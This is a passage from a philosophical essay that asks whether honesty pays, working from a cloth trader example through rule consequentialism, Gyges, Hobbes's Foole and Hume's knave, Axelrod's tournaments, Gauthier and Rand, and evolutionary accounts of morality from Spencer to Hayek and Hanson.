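Moore's remaining argument is about precedent, and it applies even to someone who judges perfectly. He thought other people would notice that the trader broke a contract but not the special circumstances that excused her. Suppose each breach leads others to break contracts without asking whether theirs are exceptions. Breaking a contract at random does 9 units of harm on average (95% of 10, less 5% of 10). A justified breach does 10 units of good, so if each one prompts more than about 1.1 others, even an infallible judge does harm by making exceptions. Keeping the breach secret doesn't entirely solve the problem, because Moore also counted the effects on the person's own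 later conduct. He thought nobody could approve of a generally wrong act once without becoming readier to approve of it again. He was even willing to punish a man for a breach that was right, since letting him off would encourage others.

Moore had no data on how many people copy someone who breaks a rule. He also restricted his advice to rules that people already keep. He wrote that where certain thefts are common practice, it is very doubtful whether one person does any good by abstaining. So he could not confidently tell a newcomer to be honest in a market where everybody cheats.

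### Two levels of thinking, and Hooker's rules

All four mechanisms work through consequences, so an act consequentialist can accept them. R. M. Hare did so in *Moral Thinking* (1981), where he distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level people follow fairly simple principles that they have learned and feel strongly about. At the critical level they work out which principles are worth having, and decide what to do when two principles conflict. Ordinary people need both levels, whereas a being with complete information and no partiality, whom Hare called the archangel, would need only the critical level.

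Like Moore, Hare kept the act-consequentialist criterion of right. By that criterion, the trader who keeps one of the five exceptional contracts acts wrongly despite following the best available advice. Hooker avoids this result by judging acts by rules. He holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it.

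Hooker's formula includes the effects of people accepting a rule as well as obeying it, because acceptance can itself reassure and deter people. It also includes the burden of teaching the code to children who start out caring mainly about themselves. Suppose a simple code has a value of 100 once people accept it and a teaching burden of 1, while a more demanding code has a value of 105 and a burden of 7. The simple code is then better, by 99 to 98. Hooker assumes that about 90% of people accept the code, because there would be no point in teaching rules about punishment if everybody accepted and obeyed it. When two codes have the same expected value, he prefers the one closer to conventional morality, since the unexpected effects of social change usually seem to be bad. The economist Friedrich Hayek took a similar thought much further in defending inherited rules.

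### Collapse and rule worship

Whenever breaking a rule would do more good, there seems to be a better rule that includes the exception. Sidgwick pointed out in *The Methods of Ethics* that anyone who allows an exception for a general reason has replaced a plain rule with a more complicated one. If one keeps adding exceptions, "keep your contracts" becomes "keep your contracts except when breaking them does more good", and rule consequentialism requires the same acts as act consequentialism.

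Hooker replies that perfect obedience to the amended rule would be better than perfect obedience to the simple one, but people have to learn rules and apply them. A trader who accepts "except when breaking does more good" is in the position of the trader in the table, who gains 50 units if she makes no errors but loses 50 with an error rate of one in ten. Long lists of exceptions are also hard to teach, give tempted people more excuses, and make customers nervous. The best code can still contain exceptions that are easy to recognise, for example that the customer has released her from the contract. I think this reply answers the collapse objection, provided that people misjudge exceptions about as often as it assumes.

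If the rules don't collapse, though, the trader must sometimes keep a contract even when she can see that breaking it would be better. Critics call this rule worship. Railton, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), adds that the best rules for everyone to accept may be ones that hardly anyone does accept, so a person who follows them alone could cause a disaster. For example, a rule of delivering cloth before payment might be excellent among honest people but ruin a trader who follows it in a market full of cheats.

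Hooker answers that the best code includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they must break other rules to do so. The arithmetic supports him, because if each of the five exceptions were worth 100 units instead of 10, the break-even error rate would rise from 5% to about 34%, and even a rather poor judge would do well to make them. The disaster rule doesn't bring back case-by-case calculation, because it applies only when far more is at stake than usual. But it is vague, as Hooker admits. It is unclear how bad a result must be to count as a disaster, and the answer may differ when the only way to prevent it is to lie, steal or injure an innocent person. This vagueness may allow a trader who badly wants to escape a contract to convince herself that keeping it would be a disaster.

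Rule worship also looks incoherent. If rules exist only to bring about good results, it is odd to keep one when breaking it would bring about better results. Hooker replies that rule consequentialism judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the rules, and does not also require everybody to maximise the good. Someone can accept it because she wants to act in ways she could defend impartially and believes these rules meet that standard.

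That defence is weak if the argument for the rules starts from the aim of producing the best results, so Hooker gives up that argument. He also objects that it assumes the consequentialist aim, which opponents dispute, and that it confuses which theory would do most good if people believed it with which theory is true. He prefers to argue from moral convictions that people hold with great confidence, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong. He claims that rule consequentialism agrees with these convictions, and justifies them impartially, better than its rivals do. For example, the usual act-consequentialist view would permit a murder that produced slightly more good than any alternative, but Hooker's rules forbid it.

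This makes Hooker's view an unusual form of the defining claim. He holds that whether an act is wrong depends on the expected results of rules, but his reason for believing this is that it fits moral convictions that don't come from studying results. If the best code turned out to permit torture for fun, his method would count that against rule consequentialism. Some critics object that a moral theory should not leave this possibility open. They think certain rules hold necessarily, while Hooker's depend on facts about human nature and how hard it is to raise children to follow them.

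### Valuing justice as a means or for itself

Long thinks that no version of indirect consequentialism can be stable, and that this follows from the logic of choice, whatever human psychology is like. Whatever a person chooses, he argues, she values either for itself or as a means to something else. Suppose the trader values justice as a means to good results. Then she is committed now to abandoning it in any situation where injustice would work better, even if no such situation ever comes up. That makes her the kind of unreliable person whom consequentialists have good reason not to want. Suppose instead that she comes to value justice for itself. Then she has stopped being a consistent consequentialist, because her choices treat justice as an end. If she merely acts as though she valued it for itself, she still values it as a means. So consequentialists have reasons to make commitments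 that they can no longer regard as purely consequentialist once they have made them. (Long has his own explanation of why justice and good results go together, which makes neither one a means to the other.)

Railton's article, published eighteen years before Long's address, contains an answer. Railton describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A coach tells him to concentrate on the game for its own sake, and when he does, he plays better and enjoys it more. He would have given up the new approach if it had made him play worse, but he isn't thinking about winning during a rally, and his love of the game is sincere. Railton says that such a person's motives meet a *counterfactual condition*, meaning that he does things for their own sake but would stop doing them if they were incompatible with his larger goal.

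A consequentialist can have motives of this kind too. Railton's example is Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her. When a friend asks about needier people, Juan says that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that nobody could if they always asked who had the most need. He would seek a different sort of life if he thought his own was morally indefensible. Similarly, the honest trader could keep a contract because she gave her word, but be willing to give up the practice if she became convinced that it made people's lives worse.

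Long could reply that the trader would still give up honesty under some conditions. But Railton points out that almost every commitment is conditional in this way. Somebody may love both a spouse and a child for their own sakes, though at most one of them can come first in a conflict, and a friendship can be real even if the friends would end it on discovering that it was ruining them both. The trader's customers should worry if she reconsiders honesty with every contract, but they have little to fear if she would reconsider it only after years of evidence about trade in general. How easily she would reconsider is a question about her psychology, so I don't think Long's dilemma can be settled by logic alone, as he intends.

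A person with such motives will still sometimes knowingly do less good than she could, which is wrong by the act-consequentialist criterion. Parfit accepts this. In his example, Clare gives her child some benefit when she could have given a stranger much greater benefits. She believes that her act is wrong, but also that it would be wrong to make herself stop loving her child, since parents who love their children do more good on the whole. Parfit calls acts like hers *blameless wrongdoing*.

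Parfit argues that it can be right to acquire a disposition and wrong to act on it, so a moral theory can require people to make themselves act wrongly without being absurd. His example does not depend on consequentialism. A criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The man knows that the criminal will later use the film to blackmail him into minor crimes, and that he will give in to save his career. He ought to let the criminal make the film, because his children's lives depend on it, but the later crimes will still be wrong.

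Parfit uses the same reasoning to defend consequentialism as a whole. He calls people who always try to do whatever would make the outcome best *pure do-gooders*. He thinks a world full of them would probably be worse than a world of people with ordinary loves and ambitions, because most happiness comes from acting on those. A consequentialist should then conclude that people ought not to become pure do-gooders, and this conclusion follows from the consequentialist criterion of right without any change to it.

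Parfit notes that this argument is about what would happen if everybody became a pure do-gooder, and that it may not hold for one person. Since most people won't change, a few pure do-gooders might do a great deal of good, and consequentialism might require someone to be one of them and give away almost all her income. One alternative is to ask what each rich person should give if all of them gave, which might be a half or a quarter of their income. That is closer to Hooker's view, but Parfit warns that some versions of it have the fault Railton found in rule consequentialism, since they require people to ignore what others will actually do.

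Railton imagines an extreme case in which a demon controls the fate of the world and punishes mankind horribly to the extent that people do not follow a Kantian morality. On such a morality, people act from universal principles rather than from calculations of results. Consequentialists would then have reason to convert to Kantianism, and perhaps to erase all memory of their own theory. Railton thinks their theory could still be true because he, like Hooker, distinguishes whether a theory is true from whether it is useful to believe.

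Many philosophers, including Hooker, reply that a moral code must be one that people could teach openly. Railton thinks this requirement begs the question, because it exempts one kind of act, teaching a moral theory, from assessment by its consequences. Readers who accept the requirement have a reason to prefer Hooker's rules, which he chooses partly for how well people could learn them. Those who side with Railton can say that the trader was wrong to be honest in an exceptional case but right to become someone who would be honest even then.

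## The view that justice pays the just person

The case for fixed rules shows, at best, that the world does better when the cloth trader keeps her contracts. She may reasonably ask whether *she* does better. Philosophers from Epicurus onward have argued that she does, and Long, who rejects their reasoning, traces it through Hobbes, Hume and Mill to the present. They usually argue that a reputation for justice benefits the person who has it, and that the most effective way to get that reputation is to be committed to justice.

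### The ring, the Foole and the knave

Plato set out the case against this tradition in Book 2 of *The Republic*, written around 375 BC. His character Glaucon reports the common opinion that justice is like medical treatment, unpleasant in itself and worth having only for its results. Most people, he says, think it best to do injustice and go unpunished, and worst to suffer it without being able to retaliate. Most cannot get away with injustice, so they agree on laws as a compromise.

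Glaucon supports this opinion with a story. A shepherd named Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible when he turns it on his finger. He goes to court, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the kingdom. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would behave exactly as an unjust man would, so people are just only because they cannot safely be unjust.

The story is about what people would do. To test whether they would be better off for doing it, Glaucon compares two whole lives. One man is perfectly unjust, but everybody thinks he is just, so he holds office, marries as he likes, profits from every deal and can afford magnificent sacrifices to the gods. The other is perfectly just, but everybody thinks he is unjust, and he is whipped, racked, blinded and impaled. Glaucon asks which man is happier. His brother Adeimantus adds that parents and poets praise justice only for the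 rewards of seeming just, so a clever young man will conclude that he should seem just without bothering to be just. Adam Smith's reason for honest dealing doesn't apply here, since the cheat's reputation never suffers. Plato answered that justice is part of a good life, whatever other people think.

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes considers an opponent he calls the "Foole". The Foole admits that agreements exist and that breaking them is called injustice, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially when the prize, such as a kingdom, would put the winner beyond anyone's power to punish him.

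Hobbes first replied that whether a choice is reasonable depends on what the person could foresee, so someone whose betrayal succeeds by luck has still chosen badly. He then argued that everyone needs allies, because nobody can survive alone where everyone is a potential enemy. People who know that a man breaks agreements whenever it suits him will not accept him as an ally. If they do, they have made a mistake that he could not reasonably have counted on. A successful rebel also teaches others to rebel against him in the same way.

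Hobbes's reply assumes that a man who breaks an agreement thereby declares his policy to everyone, but a sensible Foole would keep it secret. Other people's mistakes are also sometimes foreseeable. The trader who leaves town before anyone unrolls the cloth, for example, can safely count on her customers' ignorance.

In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a "sensible knave" who accepts that society needs property and that honesty is the best policy as a general rule. The knave thinks the wisest man is the one who "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". He is a much harder case for the view that justice pays than a habitual thief is, because he does hardly any damage to society and chooses carefully when to cheat.

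Hume admitted that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult" to find one that convinces him, but he offered three considerations. Honest people value peace of mind and looking back on their conduct with satisfaction. Knaves who mean to cheat in moderation are eventually tempted too far and permanently lose their reputations. Even a knave who is never caught has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws", even though the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and health, cost nothing.

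Of these, only the warning about temptation is a prediction that could sway the knave on his own terms. Hume offered no evidence for it beyond common observation, and the knaves people notice are the ones who failed. The other two concern success as flourishing, and Hume conceded that they depend on what a person already feels. Someone who feels no reluctance about treachery has lost a considerable motive to be honest, and Hume expected him to act accordingly.

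### Repeated dealings

Gyges, the Foole and the knave all profit from an act that nobody responds to. In much of ordinary life, however, we have to deal again with the people we cheat. Game theorists study such situations with repeated games, in which the same players meet more than once and can respond to what happened before.

The cloth traders' payoffs are again 3 each if both are honest and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the honest trader gets 0. After each deal, the same two traders deal again with probability *w*. One strategy, called tit for tat, is to be honest in the first deal and then do whatever the other trader did in the previous deal.

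Two traders who both play tit for tat are always honest, so each can expect 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). Somebody who always cheats a tit-for-tat player gets 5 once and 1 in each later deal, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Honesty does at least as well if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, that is, if *w* is at least 1/2.

A subtler cheat alternates between cheating and honesty, using each honest deal to restore the other trader's trust so that she can exploit it in the next. She gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which comes to 5/(1 − *w*²). Honesty does at least as well if 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, that is, if *w* is at least 2/3.

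A tit-for-tat player responds only to the last deal, so anyone who faces one is always in one of two positions, depending on whether she was honest or cheated last time. Whatever is best for her in one position is best every time she returns to it, so she has only three plans to compare: always being honest, always cheating, and alternating. So if the chance of another deal is at least 2/3, nobody can gain by cheating a tit-for-tat player. This doesn't require a very long run, since at a chance of 2/3 two traders deal with each other only three times on average.

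The threshold depends on how much a cheat can gain. Suppose two honest traders get 1 each and two cheats lose 1 each, while a cheat takes 50 from an honest trader. By the same calculation, there must be a 96% chance of another deal for honesty to do as well as either kind of cheating. The Foole's kingdom is a similar case, because the prize is so large that hardly any future could compensate for giving it up.

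Whether honesty pays also depends on how many other people are honest. The calculation above assumes that everybody else plays tit for tat. Among people who always cheat, a tit-for-tat player loses the first deal with each of them and never makes up the loss. If the chance of another deal is 2/3, a tit-for-tat player earns 9 with another tit-for-tat player and 2 with a cheat, while a cheat earns 7 from a tit-for-tat player and 3 from another cheat. Tit-for-tat players therefore earn more than cheats only if over a third of the people they meet also play tit for tat. If the chance of another deal is 90%, about 6% is enough, because honest pairs benefit from cooperating over many more deals.

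### Axelrod's tournaments

These sums involve only a few strategies. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tried to find out what works against strategies that other people have actually designed. He invited researchers who had written about the prisoner's dilemma to send him computer programs, and received 14. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. The payoffs were the same as the cloth traders', and the winner was the program with the most points over all its matches. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200. (In these games to cooperate is to deal honestly, and to defect is to cheat.)

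The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport entered tit for tat, the simplest program in the tournament, and it won with an average score of 504. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they never defected first. The eighth averaged 472, well ahead of the ninth, which averaged 401.

One entry, Joss, was close to being a sensible knave. It usually copied the other player, but about one time in ten it answered cooperation with a defection. It came twelfth, and against tit for tat it averaged 230 points, when steady cooperation would have given it 600. Each of these defections set off a string of retaliation, and after a few of them both programs were defecting constantly.

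Axelrod published an analysis of these results and invited entries for a second tournament, from the general public as well, and received 63 strategies. The players no longer knew how long a match would last, so they couldn't plan to defect in the last round. He aimed for a 0.346% chance that any move would be the last, which is well within the range where tit for tat is safe from cheats. Rapoport entered tit for tat again, and it won again. Axelrod concluded that a player should not envy the other's score, should not defect first, should return both cooperation and defection, and should not try to be too clever.

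In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) showed how far tit for tat's victory depended on the tournament's design. (This Rapoport is Amnon, not the Anatol who entered tit for tat.) Using the scores from the first tournament, they split the 15 programs into three groups of five and had the winner of each group play in a final. Over all 756,756 ways of making the groups, tit for tat won 11% of the tournaments, while another nice program won 30%. When they ranked the programs by how many opponents each outscored, tit for tat came last, because it can never outscore the player it is facing. It wins on points by doing fairly well with almost everybody. Its last place is no objection if success means the trader's own income, but it may matter a great deal if success means persistence, which depends on doing better than others.

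In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used the surviving code to rerun the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative of it, by Otto Borufsen, won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could easily have produced a different champion. When they reversed one move in a hundred to simulate mistakes, Borufsen's program dropped to tenth but still finished ahead of tit for tat.

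Mistakes lower the scores of tit-for-tat players. If one of two players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another accident happens. That accident may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. Over a very long match, the players spend equal time in each of the four possible situations and average (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round, instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. More forgiving strategies avoid this. A trader whose supplier delivers too little once should probably allow for an honest mistake.

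In a tournament of 272 strategies played without mistakes, Knight and colleagues found that tit for tat finished outside the top 16. Most of the strategies ranked above it had been trained by a computer through trial and error. They cooperated closely with one another and appeared to exploit weaker players. In an earlier study of 176 strategies, *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), tit for tat never won in 50,000 runs of the tournament. This might encourage the knave, since players benefit from cooperating with those who would punish cheating and exploiting those who wouldn't.

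Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through about 45,600 tournaments of different kinds and found none that did well in all of them. They kept Axelrod's advice to return both cooperation and defection, and not to defect first when matches are long and mistakes are absent. But they found that a little envy helps, that cleverness is fine, and that a player should match the general level of cooperation in the tournament.

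How soon matches are likely to end matters even more. In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, an earlier version of that work, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) reported that defecting strategies took over the top places once the chance of a match ending reached about 10% per round. The calculation for tit for tat put the threshold at 33%. The figures differ because the calculation assumes that every other player retaliates, whereas a mixed field contains many who don't, and defectors exploit them.

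The tournaments therefore give good support to the claim that honesty benefits you when you deal with people who will meet you again and remember what you did. They do not test the cases of Gyges or Hume's knave. Every program saw every move its opponent had made against it, so none could defect in secret or save its defections for an opponent it would never meet again.

### When a cooperative character pays

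The philosopher David Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tried to answer the Foole without relying on repeated interaction. He compared a *straightforward maximizer*, who always does whatever serves her best at the time, with a *constrained maximizer*, who is disposed to cooperate on fair terms with others like herself even when she could gain by cheating them. Gauthier argued that the constrained maximizer can expect to do better, because other people offer her chances to cooperate that they would not offer to a known straightforward maximizer.

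McClennen (2009) points out in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that constrained and straightforward maximizers will both play tit for tat in a repeated game but will act differently in the last round. So the question is whether the constrained maximizer's character still benefits her when no rounds remain.

Suppose people meet in pairs, only once. Each gets *u* if they don't cooperate and a higher payoff, *v*, if they do. Someone who exploits a cooperator gets 1, the best possible result, and the cooperator gets 0. A share *r* of the population are cooperators. When two cooperators meet, they recognise each other with chance *p*, and then cooperate. When a cooperator meets an opportunist, with chance *q* she mistakes him for a cooperator while he recognises her as one, and he exploits her. In all other cases the two don't cooperate.

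A cooperator starts from *u*. With chance *rp* she meets another cooperator and recognises him, which adds *v* − *u*. With chance (1 − *r*)*q* she falls victim to an opportunist, which costs her *u*. Her expected result is

*u* + *rp*(*v* − *u*) − (1 − *r*)*qu*.

An opportunist also starts from *u*, and with chance *rq* he finds a cooperator to exploit, which adds 1 − *u*. His expected result is

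*u* + *rq*(1 − *u*).

The cooperator does better if *rp*(*v* − *u*) is greater than *rq*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*qu*. Dividing by *rq*(*v* − *u*) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*)/(*v* − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*u*/(*r*(*v* − *u*)).

The left side compares how well cooperators find each other with how well opportunists fool them. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting others with the gain from cooperating. The second is the loss from living among opportunists, which grows as cooperators become rarer. If *u* is 1/3 and *v* is 2/3, the right side is 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

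| Share of cooperators | *p*/*q* must exceed | Highest *q* a cooperator can afford if *p* is 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 in 10 | 2.1 | 43% |
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 30% |
| 1 in 4 | 5 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 0.9% |

In a fairly honest society, a cooperative character benefits even a rather poor judge of people. Where only one person in a hundred is honest, it benefits only someone who is almost never fooled. The lone honest trader among cheats had the same problem, and it explains why Moore could not confidently tell one person to be honest where theft was common.

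The condition also shows exactly why the ring of Gyges is so hard to answer. The ring makes an opportunist look like a cooperator, so cooperators trust both equally often, and *p* equals *q*. But the first term on the right is always greater than 1, because a person gains more by exploiting somebody than by cooperating with her. So if nobody can tell the two apart, the opportunist does better however many honest people there are.

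Gauthier thought that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their characters imperfectly, but better than by guessing. The economist Robert Frank offered a reason to believe this, which *Ethics, Game Theory and Biology* (2001) summarises. Feelings such as loyalty and honesty let people take on profitable ventures that calculating partners could never risk, but only if the feelings are hard to fake and strong enough to stop people from backing out. If Frank is right, the easiest way to look trustworthy is to be trustworthy. How hard these feelings are to fake is a question of fact, and the answer surely varies. An opportunist who has fooled people all his life may know that his own *q* is well above average.

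Even if having a just character benefits someone, acting on it may not. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* separates two steps in the argument. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition, because people who have it do better. The second is that once someone has it, it is rational to act on it. The trader could accept the first step and still ask, with the customer's money already in her hand, why she should deliver the cloth. The father in Parfit's example, who does well to open himself to blackmail, is a reason not to move too quickly from the first step to the second. Gauthier's answer was that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. A critic can reply that the trader has, through luck or wisdom, become slightly irrational in a way that profits her. Either way, she earns the same and has a self-interested reason to be the sort of person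 who delivers.

A more serious limit is that Gauthier's cooperators have a reason to be fair only to people who can offer them something in return. He accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people too disabled to contribute. His argument also doesn't rule out cooperators forming a gang. *Ethics, Game Theory and Biology* mentions Plato's observation that even robbers must keep some moral rules among themselves or perish. This gives robbers a reason to be just to each other, but not to the travellers they rob.

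### Rand and the prudent predator

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand made a bolder claim, that robbing travellers doesn't benefit the robber either. In *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961), she argued that each person's own life is their proper standard of value, and that people survive by thinking and producing. Those who live by looting, fraud or enslaving others survive only because their victims think and produce. She held that they may get what they want for a moment, but over a lifetime they destroy both their victims and themselves. She cited every criminal and dictatorship as evidence.

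Her novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957) gives a more interesting reason. A swindler depends on other people's foolishness, so he has to fear their intelligence, while an honest trader would profit from it. Hobbes had said nearly the same about the person who breaks covenants, who survives only through other people's errors.

Critics reply with the *prudent predator*, who accepts most of this argument. He works for a living, has friends, and is honest nearly all the time, but he steals only when the gain is large and the risk is tiny. Rand's remarks about people who live by looting hardly apply to him, because he produces most of what he lives on. He is Hume's knave again, and he is a harder problem for Rand than for Hume, because she held that morality rests on self-interest and could not appeal to a sentiment in favour of mankind.

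Robert Nozick, in *On the Randian Argument* (1971), attacked Ayn Rand's reasoning. The fact that only living things can value anything does not show that life is each person's highest value. Even if it is, some people can survive as parasites as long as enough others produce. Not everyone could live that way, but this gives a particular person a reason to refrain only if he ought to act as everyone could act. Kant believed something like that, but Rand needed to derive it from self-interest, and Nozick thought she had not done so. Parasites might eventually run out of people to live off, but that could happen long after a particular parasite has died.

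Rand's defenders have answered in two ways. One, in Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen's *Nozick on the Randian Argument* (1978), is to read her as close to Aristotle. On their reading, her standard is the life proper to a rational being, not mere survival, so the successful parasite is alive but living badly. This makes her position more defensible, but it changes the claim. Looting now fails because it is no part of a good human life, whether or not looters come to a bad end, so dictators who die rich and old no longer count against the claim. Anyone who doubts that an occasional safe theft spoils a life will want a further argument.

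The other answer is that people need principles because nobody can foresee the consequences of each act. Leonard Peikoff, Rand's student, added in *Objectivism: The Philosophy of Ayn Rand* (1991) that one lie requires others to protect it, until the liar is at war with the facts. How much this argument proves depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a predator gains 10 from each theft and would lose 2,000 in trade and friendship over the rest of his life if caught. A theft is then worth the risk if the chance of being caught is below 1 in 200. If he believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 and is right, he gains 8 per theft on average, and his chance of being caught at least once in fifty thefts is about 5%. If the true chance is 1 in 100, he loses 10 per theft on average, and his chance of being caught at least once in fifty thefts is 39%.

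So the predator's prospects depend on how well he judges risk. Moore and Hooker's reasons for doubting anyone's judgement about exceptions apply to him too, and Hume's knave, who gives in to a tempting incident, is an example. Most people who think they have found a safe theft are probably overconfident and would do better not to attempt it. But the predator can allow for error by stealing only where the risk looks like 1 in 10,000, so that he still gains even if he is wrong by a factor of ten. Uncertainty therefore reduces the number of cases in which predation is prudent, but doesn't eliminate them.

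Hare, in *Moral Thinking*, asked how to bring up a child if one cared only about the child's own interests. This question suits the defenders of justice better than the knave's. Parents don't know whether their daughter will be a gifted liar or a good judge of risk, or what temptations she will meet. They can be fairly sure that she will deal with the same people many times, that those people will form some idea of her character, and that many of them will be honest. Under those conditions, the calculations for repeated games and for Gauthier's cooperators both favour honesty, and people will more easily detect a child who has learned to be honest only when it benefits her than one who is honest without thinking about it. Hare therefore thought a moral upbringing was the prudent choice, though it doesn't guarantee that the child will benefit.

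A grown man who knows that he lies well, feels no shame and deals mostly with strangers has information that the parents lacked. Hume could tell him that he is missing the pleasures of a clear conscience, and the tournament results give him a reason not to cheat his regular customers. But neither point shows that being honest with a stranger he will never see again would get him anything he now wants.

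## The view that what lasts is right

A cheat who lies well may live better than the people he cheats. But if we measure success by persistence, his success depends on what happens after his lifetime to his way of trading and to the towns that tolerate it. On the view that what lasts is right, this also determines whether he traded rightly.

The best argument for this view starts from the fact that a moral standard can guide only living people. Suppose a sect of a million people teaches that it is wrong to have children. A few members disobey, so each generation is half the size of the one before, and nobody joins from outside. After twenty generations, or about five hundred years, one member is left. Everyone else alive then descends from people who believed something different. The sect wanted fewer births, but it has only removed itself from a world where births continue. So conduct that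 destroys those who practise it can't be anybody's standard for long, and it may not achieve what they wanted.

This argument shows that such a standard will lose its followers. It does not by itself show that the standard was mistaken, and people who have held views of this kind disagree about whether to draw that conclusion.

### Spencer, Stephen and Hayek

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", worked out an early version of this view in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends and traced its improvement through the animal kingdom. Microscopic creatures swim at random, and nearly all of them soon starve or get eaten. A cod has to lay a million eggs for two to reach breeding age. An elephant finds food at a distance, defends itself and lives for decades. Spencer multiplied the length of a life by its "breadth",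 because an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish but the cuttlefish does far more in its lifetime.

In judging how evolved conduct is, Spencer also counted how well a creature raises its young and how it affects others. A hawk can feed its brood only by killing small birds, and Spencer thought conduct that succeeds at the expense of others could still improve. He thought conduct would reach its highest form only in permanently peaceful societies, where people pursue their ends without hindering one another and often help one another. He concluded that the conduct we call good is the more evolved conduct.

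But Spencer then asked whether evolution might have been a mistake. He answered that prolonging life is good only if life brings more pleasure than pain, and that pessimists and optimists both accept this test. If picking a man's pocket cheered him up, he said, nobody would count it as a crime. So Spencer treated persistence as a sign of right conduct, but thought conduct was right because it produced happiness. His theory depends on persistence and happiness going together. He expected human nature to adapt to social life until people enjoyed doing their duty and no longer felt obliged to do it.

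In *The Science of Ethics* (1882), Leslie Stephen applied the test of survival to society. According to The Spectator's summary that June, he thought the moral law requires the qualities that tend to make a society healthy and strong when its members have them. He did not promise that virtue would benefit each person, and accepted that there would still be martyrs. A week later The Spectator objected that this test would have condemned Socrates, whose moral questioning tended to dissolve the society he lived in. Stephen could defend Socrates only by being certain that a healthier society would replace the old one, and no ordinary person could have been certain of that.

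Friedrich Hayek applied the idea to particular rules in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). In his account, people adopted private property, honesty and contract without foreseeing the benefits, and often disliked these rules. But groups that kept them grew richer and more numerous, partly through births and partly by drawing in outsiders, and the rules spread with the groups. He argued that billions of people are now alive only because such rules make trade among strangers possible, and that many would starve if the world gave them up. Hayek added that many founders of religions had attacked property and the family, but that the surviving religions support both. The Shakers, a Christian sect that held goods in common and forbade marriage, fit his pattern well. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have two or three now.

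Hayek denied that growth makes morals right. He said that he did not call the results of selection good, any more than he thought cockroaches had moral value for having survived so long. He argued instead that people who want billions to go on living must keep the rules that make it possible to feed them.

Even that more modest argument needs a mechanism, because cheats take over in a single population of traders who meet at random. Suppose instead that two towns of 100 traders each never mix. The first starts with 90 honest traders and the second with 10. The payoffs are the same as before, but each town now grows in proportion to what its traders earn on average.

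| Generation | Honest in the first town | Honest in the second town | Honest overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 2% | 59% |
| 2 | 75% | under 1% | 64% |
| 3 | 63% | under 1% | 59% |
| 4 | 48% | under 1% | 47% |

For two generations honesty becomes less common in each town but more common overall, because the honest town grows much faster. Then the cheats inside the first town catch up. The gain lasts only if something keeps the towns different, for example if honest traders leave to found new towns, or if a town expels its cheats. Hayek's argument therefore depends on how often groups split, die out and take in newcomers, and on whether newcomers adopt the local rules. Groups also inherit many practices at once. Rome grew with both a sophisticated law of contract and millions of slaves, and we can't tell from its growth alone which of them helped.

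### Hanson on cultural drift and taking sides

The economist Robin Hanson offers a pessimistic version of Hayek's argument. He thinks selection among cultures used to keep morals adapted to survival but has now nearly stopped. He set this out in the essay *Beware Cultural Drift*, which he discussed on The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift* (2024). *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk he gave on the same argument at the Manifest conference that year.

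Hanson starts from the claim that evolution between species contributes more to adaptation than evolution within them, and says the same of cultures. In the past there were many cultures, and famine and war often destroyed them, so the customs that later generations inherited had been through strong selection. Now there are far fewer cultures, and famine and war rarely destroy one. Customs change faster than ever, but little removes the changes that make a culture less able to last. He calls this cultural drift and interprets falling birth rates as a result of it.

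Drift matters for the reliability claim because it weakens the link between a custom's survival and its usefulness. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson's wish to assume that the mere existence of his culture suggests it "will probably do well by me". That inference is reasonable for customs that have survived while many rivals failed, but poor for customs that appeared sixty years ago in a rich and peaceful world.

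Hanson suggests that the Amish and Mennonites, who have large families and double in number about every twenty years, might dominate in a few centuries. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and at that rate they would number about 400 million in two hundred years and 13 billion in three hundred. If they doubled every forty years instead, they would number about 72 million after three hundred. Such forecasts assume that habits stay fixed for ten generations or more, and Hanson calls the projection naive.

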